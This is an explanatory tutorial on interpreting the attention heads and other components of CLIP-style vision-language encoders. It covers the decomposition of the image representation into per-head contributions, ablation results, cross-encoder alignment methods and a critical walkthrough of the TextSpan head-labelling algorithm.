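# How to Interpret Attention Heads and Other Components of Vision-Language Encoders

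## The parts of a CLIP image encoder and what a role is

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and the two vectors are similar when the sentence fits the picture. Models of this kind are called vision-language encoders, and other systems use their image vectors to classify pictures, outline objects in them and generate new ones. The image encoder computes its vector using several hundred attention heads and many thousands of neurons. Nobody designed these parts for particular jobs, but some behave in ways that seem to fit a short description, such as "colours" or "animals". Much of the research on CLIP's internals consists of finding and checking such descriptions.

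### Training on image-text pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768. The image encoder and the text encoder each end in a linear projection that gives their outputs the same number of dimensions, 768 in ViT-L/14. The space that contains these image and text vectors is called the joint space. The vectors are comparable only because of the training objective, not because of anything in the architecture.

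CLIP's training objective uses cosine similarity, which for an image vector u and a text vector v is ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the inner product divided by both lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A batch of N pairs gives an N × N table of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, the table has over a billion entries. For each image, a softmax function turns the (scaled) similarities to all N texts into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right text. The same loss is calculated for each text against all the images, and the training loss averages the two. CLIP learns this way without any list of categories. The loss falls whenever an image vector retains something that distinguishes its own text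 from the 32,767 others, which could be an object, a place, a colour, a number of people or a word on a sign.

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it can sort images into a dataset's categories without training on that dataset's labelled examples. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, one writes each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns each picture to the category whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. The answer depends only on which similarity is largest, so a change inside the encoder can move the image vector a good deal without changing the answer.

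### One image through the encoder

CLIP's image encoder comes in several architectures. Work on attention heads concerns the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. In ViT-L/14, the encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a position embedding to each vector, because the network could not otherwise distinguish patches by their location in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the 256 patch vectors. The class token has the same starting value for every image, and its final state becomes the image representation.

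These 257 tokens pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small two-layer network. Each block computes an update from a normalised copy of the tokens and adds it to the unnormalised tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream.

Information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks, each of which has 16 attention heads working in parallel. At the class token, a head computes an attention weight for each of the 257 tokens, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies each token's vector by its own value-output matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results, a vector of 1,024 numbers, to the class token's residual stream. The weights determine which places in the image the head draws on, and the matrix determines what information from those places it passes on, so two heads with identical attention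 weights can still add quite different vectors.

An MLP block processes each token separately. In a vision transformer of this size, the block has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the token's coordinates and passing it through a fixed nonlinear function. It then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the token. What a neuron adds therefore always lies along the same line, and only the amount varies.

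After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token, normalises it and projects it from 1,024 dimensions to the 768 of the joint space. By then the image has passed through 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the final vector into the contributions of each part, which are also vectors in the joint space. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) bases its method on this, comparing a single head's contribution with the vector of any sentence, just as one compares a whole image. A plain vision transformer lacks the fixed vocabulary that one can use to interpret a language model's internal states. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand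 for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". CLIP's text encoder supplies candidate words but does not determine which of them is right.

### A number from a neuron, a vector from a head

A neuron produces one number per image at the class token. At the patches it produces one number per patch, and one has to take the largest or the average to get a single number for the image. We can then rank images by how strongly they activate the neuron. We can't yet rank images this way for a head, because its output for each image, once projected to the joint space, is a vector of 768 numbers, and vectors have no natural order.

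Suppose a head's output has two dimensions, one aligned with the text embedding of "red" and the other with the text embedding of "black and white".

| Image | Along "red" | Along "black and white" | Norm (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Newspaper photograph | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Forest | −4 | −3 | 5 |

The forest ranks first by norm and last along either direction. All three rankings are correct, but each measures something different. A researcher who shows a head's "top images" has picked one of these rankings, knowingly or not.

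Published work has made both choices. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses the norm of a head's output at the class token as a "firing statistic" to decide on which images to suppress heads that carry written text. The norm measures how much a head writes, but not what it writes. It can also mislead when a head adds nearly the same long vector for every image, unless one first subtracts the head's average output. Gandelsman and colleagues instead choose a sentence and rank images by the inner product between the sentence's vector and the head's contribution. In a separate experiment, they compare a head's outputs on two images, which requires a reference image instead of a sentence.

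The distinction also limits which evaluation tools apply. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns an input into a single number. This covers neurons and directions, but the paper explicitly excludes attention heads. A head paired with a chosen direction fits the definition, but each direction gives a different unit, and units from the same head may need different labels.

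### From labelled units to labelled heads

Researchers were labelling the parts of image models before CLIP. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues labelled the units of convolutional networks, which preceded vision transformers. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured their overlap with human annotations of 1,197 concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the total area covered by the two. When they randomly rotated one layer's representation, which preserves all its information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the result depended on which directions in the representation were examined. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objected that few units passed even this low threshold, and that overlap with a concept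 does not establish that the unit plays that concept's part in the network's predictions. Late in 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues labelled CLIP's attention heads using sentences instead of annotated regions, and the objection about function applies to those labels too.

### What a role label can mean

A good test case is L22H11, which is head 11 in layer 22, counting from zero, of a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenAI's own model was trained separately, so its L22H11 is a different head. Gandelsman and colleagues use an algorithm called TextSpan to choose sentences for each head. The top five for L22H11 included "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color", and they named the head "Colors".

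A role is a claim about what a component does. Someone who calls L22H11 a colour head could be claiming that colours in the image drive the head's output (selectivity), that the vectors it writes lie along the directions of colour phrases in the joint space (content), or that CLIP relies on the head when an answer depends on colour (use). The sentence list is evidence about content, because the algorithm picked those sentences for how well they account for the variation in what the head writes.

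A head can write the right kind of content but have the wrong selectivity. For example, if a head writes "yellow" for a black-and-white photograph of a banana, the content is a colour, but the fruit's shape triggered it. A collection of ordinary photographs will rarely expose this, because most bananas in it are yellow. Testing selectivity requires recolouring the same picture, or keeping the colours and swapping the object, and checking images that should not activate the head as well as images that should.

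The opposite case is a head that responds to saturated red and writes something close to "a stop sign". Someone labeling it from sorted images would call it "red", which describes its input correctly but not its output. Language models show a similar gap. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on what triggers a feature with descriptions based on what the feature does to the output. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract, and combining the two kinds was more faithful than using either alone. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same distinction, between the function from input to activation and the function from activation to the network's output. They study only the first, but they consider both equally important and allow that one unit may need two different explanations.

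In CLIP, it helps to distinguish the content a component writes to the output from its use, meaning whether the model's answers depend on that content. One can read what a late head writes directly in the joint space, without intervening on the model. But a head might respond to colour and write colour and still be dispensable, either because other parts carry the same information or because the task is to tell dog breeds apart and colour rarely decides it. Showing that the model uses a head therefore requires an intervention such as ablation, in which one removes the head's output and measures how much worse the model performs.

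Experiments on convolutional networks gave early reason to doubt that selectivity predicts use. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a comparison that found little relationship between how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image and how much accuracy fell when the experimenters removed it. When they counted only the worst-affected class, they found a weak correlation of about −0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a single class, but many did not matter. Removing neurons one at a time may understate their importance, however. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy across units makes such tests hard to interpret, and that removing many units together had suggested that selectivity helps. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability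 research* (2020) takes their results to show that networks do not need to learn it. These experiments show that selectivity does not always indicate use, but none were done on CLIP heads, so they do not show how often the two differ in CLIP.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can be a poor guide to when it affects the model's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different images.

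Use can also occur without the other two. For example, a head in layer 5 might collect information that a colour head in layer 22 later uses. The layer 5 head's output might not resemble any colour phrase or vary with any particular colour, yet CLIP would fail on colour questions without it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found a related separation in language models. It ranked heads by their causal effect on a task, and again by how consistently they represented the task's concept across question formats. The top 20 heads on each list had almost no overlap, although both kinds were at similar depths.

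Attention weights, which can be drawn as a heatmap over the picture, show where a head drew its information from but not what it passed on. If the heatmap is concentrated on a red car, the head may have passed on the car's colour, its make or nothing of consequence. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images in text, describes heads that attend heavily to image tokens without carrying anything relevant to the task. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) sorted heads in such models by whether they attended to the right image and whether their output contained recoverable information about that image. Depending on the model, 35 to 47 heads met both criteria, 53 to 65 met only the first, and a similar number met only the second.

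## Splitting the image representation into contributions

To compare a head's output with a sentence, we have to separate that output from everything else in the image vector. We can do this because the residual stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by the projection matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results.

### From layers to heads and tokens

Number the tokens of ViT-L-14 from 0 to 256, with the class token as token 0, and let z(i,l) be token i after layer l. Layer l adds one vector to the class token from its attention block, a(l), and another from its MLP block, m(l):

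z(0,l) = z(0,l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Applying this 24 times, from the last layer back to the first, gives the final state as the starting value plus 48 updates. Gandelsman and colleagues multiply every term by the projection matrix P. Leaving normalisation aside for now, this gives the image vector M(I) of an image I:

M(I) = P·z(0,0) + Σ P·a(l) + Σ P·m(l)

Both sums run over the layers. Each term is a direct contribution, the vector that a part of the network adds to the image vector without passing through later layers. The first term is the same for every image, so it cannot help tell images apart.

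The attention terms split further, because an attention block adds up what each head reads from each token:

a(l) = Σ α(i,l,h)·W_VO(l,h)·z(i,l−1), summed over heads h and tokens i

Each combination of token, layer and head therefore makes its own contribution:

c(i,l,h) = P·α(i,l,h)·W_VO(l,h)·z(i,l−1)

The formula's terms apply from right to left. The head multiplies the token z(i,l−1) entering the layer by the value-output matrix W_VO, then scales the result by the attention weight α. P then maps this into the joint space. For one image, ViT-L-14 produces 24 layers × 16 heads × 257 tokens = 98,688 of these vectors.

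Adding c(i,l,h) over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding it over all layers and heads gives the contribution of one token. Suppose a very small model has two heads and represents a picture with three tokens, one each for a red bus, some sky and a tree. The table gives the inner product of each contribution with the text vector for "red".

| | Bus | Sky | Tree | Head's total |
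|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Head B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Token's total | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Adding either the row totals or the column totals gives the bottom right cell, which is the inner product of the attention part of the image vector with "red". Cosine similarity divides every cell by the same lengths, those of the image vector and the text vector, so the split also holds for the similarity score. Head B writes towards "red" from two tokens and away from it from the third, and these contributions cancel to give a total of zero. A small total therefore does not necessarily mean that a head is inactive.

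Contributions can also be grouped by patch and layer. *TraceCLIP* (2026) sums the contributions of all heads in a layer, giving each patch one vector per layer. It treats these vectors as local descriptions of the image and compares them with text.

The sum is exact for a given image, but it does not make CLIP a linear model. The attention weights come from a softmax and change with the image, and the decomposition uses the values computed for that image. As Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, the token in such a term belongs to the component's input and not to the input image. By a late layer, a token that started as a patch of sky has collected information from other patches, so a head that reads from it may be picking up something about a bus elsewhere in the image. A heatmap of token contributions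 may therefore highlight the sky when the information came from the bus.

### Layer normalisation

The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which CLIP applies in two places. The one that causes difficulty comes after the last layer, just before the projection. It turns the class token x into

LN(x) = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's 1,024 coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division is a problem because σ depends on all the contributions together, so we can't normalise them one at a time.

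Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the image through the model, recording μ and σ, and treating both as constants. For that image, normalisation then consists of multiplying and adding a fixed vector. They absorb the multiplier γ/√(σ² + ε) into P and divide the fixed vector equally among all the c(i,l,h) terms. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives a similar proof, in which one projection matrix absorbs the normalisation and the leftover bias is divided equally among the terms.

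The equal division is a convention, since any other division would give the same total. Within one image, it adds the same vector to every head, so it does not change the differences between heads. This shared vector varies slightly between images because μ and σ vary. Subtracting a head's average over a dataset removes most of the shared vector, which is another reason to subtract the average before ranking images by norm.

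Treating σ as a constant introduces an error when a researcher removes a contribution, because the removal would also change σ in the real network. This change would rescale nearly the whole image vector by one factor, and cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the effect on zero-shot classification should be small.

Layer normalization is also applied to the input of each attention and MLP block. Each head therefore receives LN(z) instead of z, and *TraceCLIP* uses LN(z) in its version of c(i,l,h). The sum over blocks stays valid because it includes only the blocks' outputs.

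### Choosing which parts to study

Each image has 98,688 vectors, too many to inspect, so the next step is to find the components whose direct contributions affect CLIP's answers. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with mean-ablation. They replace a component's contribution to each image's representation with its average contribution over the ImageNet validation set, recompute the sum and measure zero-shot accuracy. Using the average instead of zero preserves whatever the component adds to every image, so the drop in accuracy reflects only the part that varies from image to image.

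The experiments used three OpenCLIP models. One experiment averaged the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks at once. Another averaged the terms in which heads read from the class token itself (i = 0), and then both groups were averaged together.

| Model | Full model | MLPs averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
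| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

ViT-L-14 loses only 1.13 percentage points without the direct contributions of its 24 MLP blocks, while ViT-B-16 loses 3.18. ViT-B-16 also does slightly better with both groups averaged than with only the MLPs averaged, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are not worth interpreting.

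Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of more and more attention blocks with their averages across images, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell sharply. In ViT-L-14 these are layers 20 to 23, numbered from zero as in the names of heads. Each has 16 heads, and the researchers go on to describe these 64 of the model's 384 heads with text.

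Ablation on ImageNet is a sensible way to choose which heads to study first, but the choice depends on the task. ImageNet mostly tests object recognition. The output of a head that responds to the number of people or the words on a sign could vary greatly between images without changing many ImageNet classifications. For a different task, it would be better to repeat the ablation on that task than to assume that the same 64 heads matter.

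Two other papers provide some further evidence for concentrating on late attention. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* also finds that attention terms dominate in a ViT-B-16, although its analysis uses just two images, an albatross and a tabby cat in unusual settings. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to all 384 heads of a ViT-L-14 and looked for heads that carry information about gender. The four they selected were all in the final layers. But they ranked heads by their direct contributions, which tends to favour late heads even if earlier heads do much of the processing needed to recognise gender.

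### What the sum leaves out

A direct contribution covers only one of the ways a component can affect the output. A head writes to all 257 tokens, but the encoder discards the 256 patch tokens at the end, so what the head writes to them makes no direct contribution. It can reach the image vector only if a later head reads it.

The earlier example, where a colour head in layer 22 uses the output of a layer 5 head, is one such case. If the layer 5 head adds almost the same vector to the class token for every image, averaging its direct contribution changes almost nothing, even if the colour head depends heavily on that head.

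The contribution c(i,l,h) of a late head is computed from the token z(i,l−1), which is the sum of the token's starting value and everything that earlier blocks have added to it. The contribution therefore includes pieces that began as the output of earlier components, but the decomposition assigns all of them to the late head. Earlier components also influence which tokens the late head attends to, and because of the softmax, that influence does not split into a sum.

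A component's indirect effect is its effect on the output through later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues list the omission of indirect effects as a limitation of their method. Their next paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), measures how MLP neurons affect the output through later attention heads in OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B-32. Replacing only these contributions with their averages, for every neuron in layer 9, reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. The most important neurons by this measure were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. So the MLPs, which look nearly dispensable in the table above, supply much of the information that the late heads pass to the output. The table's results come from a different CLIP model, but the paper reports the same pattern in a ViT-L-14,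 with a smaller drop spread over more layers.

If a component has a negligible direct effect, little of what it adds to the class token both varies between images and passes through the final projection. The model may still use the component in other ways.

Disabling a component while the model runs measures its effect on the output through every route at once, but later components may make up for the missing one. In the same ViT-B-32, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of layer 9's neurons with their averages and let the later layers respond. They call this measurement the "indirect effect", although it also includes any direct effect. Accuracy fell only to 52.3%, a smaller loss than from averaging the single route through attention. They attribute the difference to this compensation, known as self-repair.

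The evidence on self-repair is more detailed for language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated one attention head at a time and measured how the direct contributions of neurons in the final MLP layer changed. Roughly 60% of the neurons barely changed. The neurons that compensated most almost always had a negative direct effect in the intact model. They normally cancel part of the answer, and presumably cancel less of it when the head is ablated. These results come from language models, so they don't show how common the mechanism is in CLIP.

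Papers that report "ablating a head" in CLIP may have changed only the head's direct contribution or intervened inside the network. Yasser and colleagues change only the direct contribution, by replacing the head's projected output with its average. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, intervene inside the network. They multiply a head's attention weights on the image tokens by 0.1 and rescale the weights to add up to one, so that the head attends mostly to the class token. This also changes the input to every later layer. They tested each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B model and found that suppressing a single head could raise average recall on an image search task from 79.9% to 81.1%. That figure combines the loss of the head's own output with the resulting changes in later layers, so we can't compare it with the result of a direct ablation.

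The difference between the two methods shrinks towards the end of the network. Only one MLP block and the final normalisation follow the heads in the last layer. Seven blocks, three of them attention blocks, follow the heads in layer 20, so even some of the 64 selected heads may matter mainly through how later blocks use their output.

### Encoders other than CLIP's vision transformer

Part of the method applies easily to other architectures. CLIP's ResNet encoders end in an attention layer that pools the image into one vector, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits that layer's output by head and token in much the same way. The method is harder to apply to encoders outside the CLIP family. Many have a more complicated structure than a plain vision transformer, and they have no text encoder, so their contributions cannot be compared with text.

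Balasubramanian and colleagues automate the derivation with an algorithm called RepDecompose, which starts at the final representation and works backwards through the recorded operations that produced it. It follows both branches of an addition and applies linear operations to each piece separately. It keeps heads and tokens as separate pieces where the network combines them. It treats layer normalisation as linear in the way described above, divides bias terms equally, and stops when it reaches a nonlinear operation. It also stops at the input of each component, which restricts the result to direct contributions. Without that restriction, it could also return contributions along longer routes, but the number of terms would grow very quickly, and the paper leaves these routes for future work. RepDecompose also doesn't split convolutional blocks.

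Balasubramanian and colleagues used the algorithm to repeat the layer ablation on six encoders, removing layers from the last one backwards. In CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on other image collections, ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after they removed the last few layers. In the four encoders trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it reached zero only after they removed more than half the layers. MaxViT lost very little accuracy without its last four layers. They conclude that the ImageNet-trained models store useful features redundantly across layers. The rule of looking only at the last four attention layers comes from CLIP, so it should be checked again for any other model. In their analysis, they kept the last 10 layers of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, counting attention and MLP blocks as separate layers, and the last 20 of MaxViT.

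#### Mapping contributions into CLIP's space

For the missing text encoder, they borrow CLIP's. A second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map fₖ for each component k, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector pointing the same way as CLIP's vector for the same image. It minimises the average of

1 − cos(Σ fₖ(cₖ), z_CLIP)

plus a penalty, λ Σ ‖fₖᵀfₖ − I‖, for maps that are far from orthogonal. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The penalty is there because a map that stretched some directions could make a texture component look like a shape component. The paper proves that if the maps are to preserve the order of vectors by length, both within a component and between components, each must be an orthogonal map multiplied by one shared constant. Training requires images but no labels.

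The learned map adds a source of error that does not arise when one studies CLIP itself. The alignment term depends only on the sum, so if two components both vary with whether a photograph was taken indoors, the maps can move some of the "indoor" content from one to the other without changing the total. The penalty makes this harder but does not rule it out. Also, if DINO distinguishes things that CLIP does not, text encoded by CLIP is unlikely to describe the difference.

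The error can be measured for DeiT because its ImageNet classifier has a vector for each of the 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on each component with these vectors to get ten class names, then repeated this with the mapped contributions and CLIP's text vectors for the classes. The match rate is the average share of the ten names that agree exactly.

| Method | Match rate | Average cosine distance from CLIP's vector |
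|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Names picked at random would match about 1% of the time, so the maps clearly preserve some information, but on average fewer than two names in ten match. For one component, DeiT's own class vectors gave a list of indoor things such as "wardrobe", "refrigerator" and "bathtub". The best version of the map kept "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen" but added "red wolf", "Norwich Terrier" and "gyromitra" (a fungus). A reader who saw only the second list might still guess furniture, but with much less reason for confidence.

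The match rate is probably a harsh measure, since it counts "filing cabinet" in place of "medicine cabinet" as a failure. Some disagreement may also come from differences between DeiT's class vectors and CLIP's text vectors, which no map of the image representations would remove. However, the maps were trained on the ImageNet validation images and the cosine distance was also measured on ImageNet, so the maps may fit other kinds of images less well.

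#### Ranking components for a property

Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pair of component and property because they find that one component often encodes several properties and that several components often encode the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components respond weakly to any property but encode it well in combination.

To score components for "pattern", they encode phrases such as "spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and "checkered pattern" with CLIP and make the resulting directions orthogonal. For each direction, they measure how far the component's mapped contribution extends along it in every image, and do the same for the complete representation. The score is the correlation between these two lists of numbers, averaged over the directions. Sorting by score gives the best components for a property or the best properties for a component. To find components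 specific to one property, they look for those whose score for that property exceeds their next highest score by the most.

As a check, they also ranked components by how well each component's similarity to a phrase followed CLIP's own image-text similarity. The average rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.684 for DeiT to 0.849 for MaxViT, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was weaker for some properties, such as shape in DINOv2, at 0.510. However, both rankings use the same learned maps, so comparing them would not reveal an error in the maps.

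Their image searches depend less on the maps, because they used the scores to choose components but compared images in the encoder's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, and searching with the "fabric" components returned bags of similar glossy material. This supports their claim that the specialisation belongs to the encoder and was not created by the alignment. However, they gave examples rather than a measured success rate, and they adjusted the number of components separately for each image.

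Like any correlation, the score also does not depend on size. A component that writes a hundredth as much as another still gets the maximum score for a property if its contribution correlates perfectly with the whole representation, even though removing that direct contribution might change nothing. A high score shows that a component carries information about the property, but one still has to check how much the component adds to the image vector.

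## Describing a head with text

To score components for a property such as "pattern", a researcher has to think of that property first. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues published with their decomposition, doesn't require this. It takes one head and a description pool (a fixed list of candidate texts) and picks the texts that account for most of the variation in the head's output. A person or a language model then reads the chosen texts and gives the head a name such as "Colors".

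### How TextSpan picks texts

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run K images through CLIP and stack the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix. In ViT-L-14, each row has 768 numbers.
2. Encode the M texts in the pool, and project each text vector onto the span of the head's outputs, meaning all the vectors one can make by scaling and adding those outputs. This discards the part of each text that the head cannot write.
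3. For each text, take the inner product with every head output, which gives K numbers, and compute their variance. Add the text with the largest variance to the list.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every head output and from every text in the pool.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has m texts.

If r is the projected vector of the chosen text, step 4 replaces each head output c with

c − (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²)·r

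and does the same to the other texts. Without this step, near-duplicates would fill the list. A head that varied mainly with redness would get one sentence about red after another. Once the algorithm has removed r, a text that closely resembles it has almost nothing left.

The goal is a set T of m texts with the highest explained variance:

V(T) = (1/K) Σ ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

Here c_avg is the head's average output, and Proj_T projects onto the span of the texts in T. Principal component analysis solves a similar problem exactly, but the directions it finds have no text descriptions. When the directions must come from a pool of texts, no formula gives the exact solution, and there are too many sets of 60 texts to try them all. TextSpan therefore picks the best available text in each round without revisiting earlier choices.

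### From a list to a name

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of their ViT-L-14, using a pool of 3,498 sentences. The table shows what the top five texts describe, in order, for three of the heads they named.

| Head | Subjects of the top five texts | Name |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Charcoal grey, sepia tones, a plain white backdrop, stark black and white, red | Colors |
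| L23H10 | Six subjects, four people, the numbers 3, 10 and 15 | Counting |
| L21H11 | The Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | Geo-locations |

Each name fits its list, but other names would fit too. Four of the five texts for L22H11 describe pictures with little or no colour, so the head may separate colourful pictures from monochrome ones without distinguishing hues. L21H9 seems more likely to distinguish hues, since its list starts with blue, purple, pink and orange. Calling both heads "Colors" would hide this difference. The list for L23H10 mixes groups of people with numbers, which could mean quantities or written numerals. It is therefore unclear whether the head counts things, as the name "Counting" suggests, or recognises digits, which would make it respond to different images.

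A name doesn't identify a single head either. L21H1 and L22H13 both have lists of places and share three of their top five sentences. The paper's head numbers are also inconsistent. It attributes a list of textures, starting with "Artwork with pointillism technique", to L23H12 in its selection of example heads but to L22H0 in its full listing.

Naming heads by hand is slow when there are many heads and several models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labelled five heads by hand, gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and had it label the rest. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan does not assign concept labels itself, and adds a score for how consistently a head's texts fit the label. A check like this is necessary because a language model asked what five texts have in common will nearly always give an answer, even if the texts have little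 in common.

### A worked example

Suppose we run four pictures through a head whose output has two dimensions. The pool contains only "red" = (1, 0), "blue" = (−1, 0) and "square" = (0, 1). The last three columns give the inner products.

| Picture | Head output | "red" | "blue" | "square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 1) | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Blue square | (−3, 1) | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Red circle | (3, −1) | 3 | −3 | −1 |
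| Blue circle | (−3, −1) | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Variance | | 9 | 9 | 1 |

"Red" and "blue" tie because variance ignores sign. If the algorithm picks "red", step 4 sets the first coordinate of every output to zero and turns "blue" into (0, 0), so "blue" cannot be picked later. The algorithm picks "square" second, which accounts for everything that remains. The resulting list is "red, square", although "blue, square" would have been just as accurate. A reader might conclude that the head detects red squares, but it writes a vector of the same length for all four pictures.

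Now suppose that most of "red" and "blue" lies outside the head's span, so step 2 shortens them to (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0). The inner products with "red" become ±0.9, and their variance falls to 0.81. "Square" still has a variance of 1, so it ranks first. The head's total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so "square" explains a tenth of it, while the direction of the shortened "red" would have explained nine tenths.

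This happens because step 3 does not correct for the length of the projected text. Dividing each variance by ‖r‖² would give 9 for "red" and 1 for "square", as before. Choosing "square" does make sense if the aim is to find the text whose match with images the head changes most, since ⟨c, t⟩ is the amount that the head adds to an image's match with text t. V(T) also favours "square" if T contains the full text vectors, because most of the "red" vector then lies in directions the head never writes to. But people tend to take the top text as the main thing a head writes, which would be wrong here. The second round picks "red" or "blue", so the complete list recovers everything, but its order is misleading when people read only the first five texts out of 60.

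A length of 0.3 is not unusual. In ViT-L-14, each head passes its input through a bottleneck of 1,024 / 16 = 64 numbers, so its outputs span only about 64 of the joint space's 768 dimensions. A text vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction would keep about √(64/768) ≈ 0.29 of its length after projection. The length varies from text to text, and the algorithm favours texts that keep more of their length.

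All of this follows from the printed algorithm, but an implementation can differ. Yasser and colleagues, for instance, describe running TextSpan with a rank-80 singular value decomposition, which keeps the 80 directions that account for most of a matrix. The printed pseudocode does not mention this step. If the code rescales the projected texts to equal length, "red" ranks first again, so it is worth checking the released code before relying on the order of a list.

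### Sixty texts in sixty-four dimensions

The main evidence for TextSpan is a reconstruction test. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto that head's 60 texts, and replaced the contributions of the MLPs and earlier attention layers with their averages. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Part of the 2.48-point loss comes from the averaging rather than the texts, since averaging the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points.

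So the projection loses little, but the outputs of a head span only about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions within that span leave out just four. Even 60 random directions would retain 60/64 (94%) of the variance on average, and TextSpan should do better because it looks for directions with high variance. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the chosen sentences, so the accuracy would still be 72.77% if someone replaced each sentence with a nonsense phrase and kept its vector.

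A comparison between two pools supports this. Gandelsman and colleagues built a second pool of 28,767 sentences, about eight times as many as the general pool, by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of the images in each ImageNet class without mentioning the class name. The larger pool gave higher accuracy with short lists. With 60 texts per head, the two pools performed about equally well, although their sentences were different.

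The choice of directions matters more for short lists. Ten random directions would retain only about 16% of a head's variance on average, so ten well-chosen texts could do much better. As baselines, Gandelsman and colleagues also ran TextSpan on the 3,498 most common English words and on 3,498 random vectors. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every list size from 10 to 60. The paper reports the random-vector result only as a curve, which is most useful at the short list sizes. If the pool is projected onto the head's span first, the curves should be close together by 60. Random vectors are a fairly strong baseline because the algorithm selects the best of 3,498.

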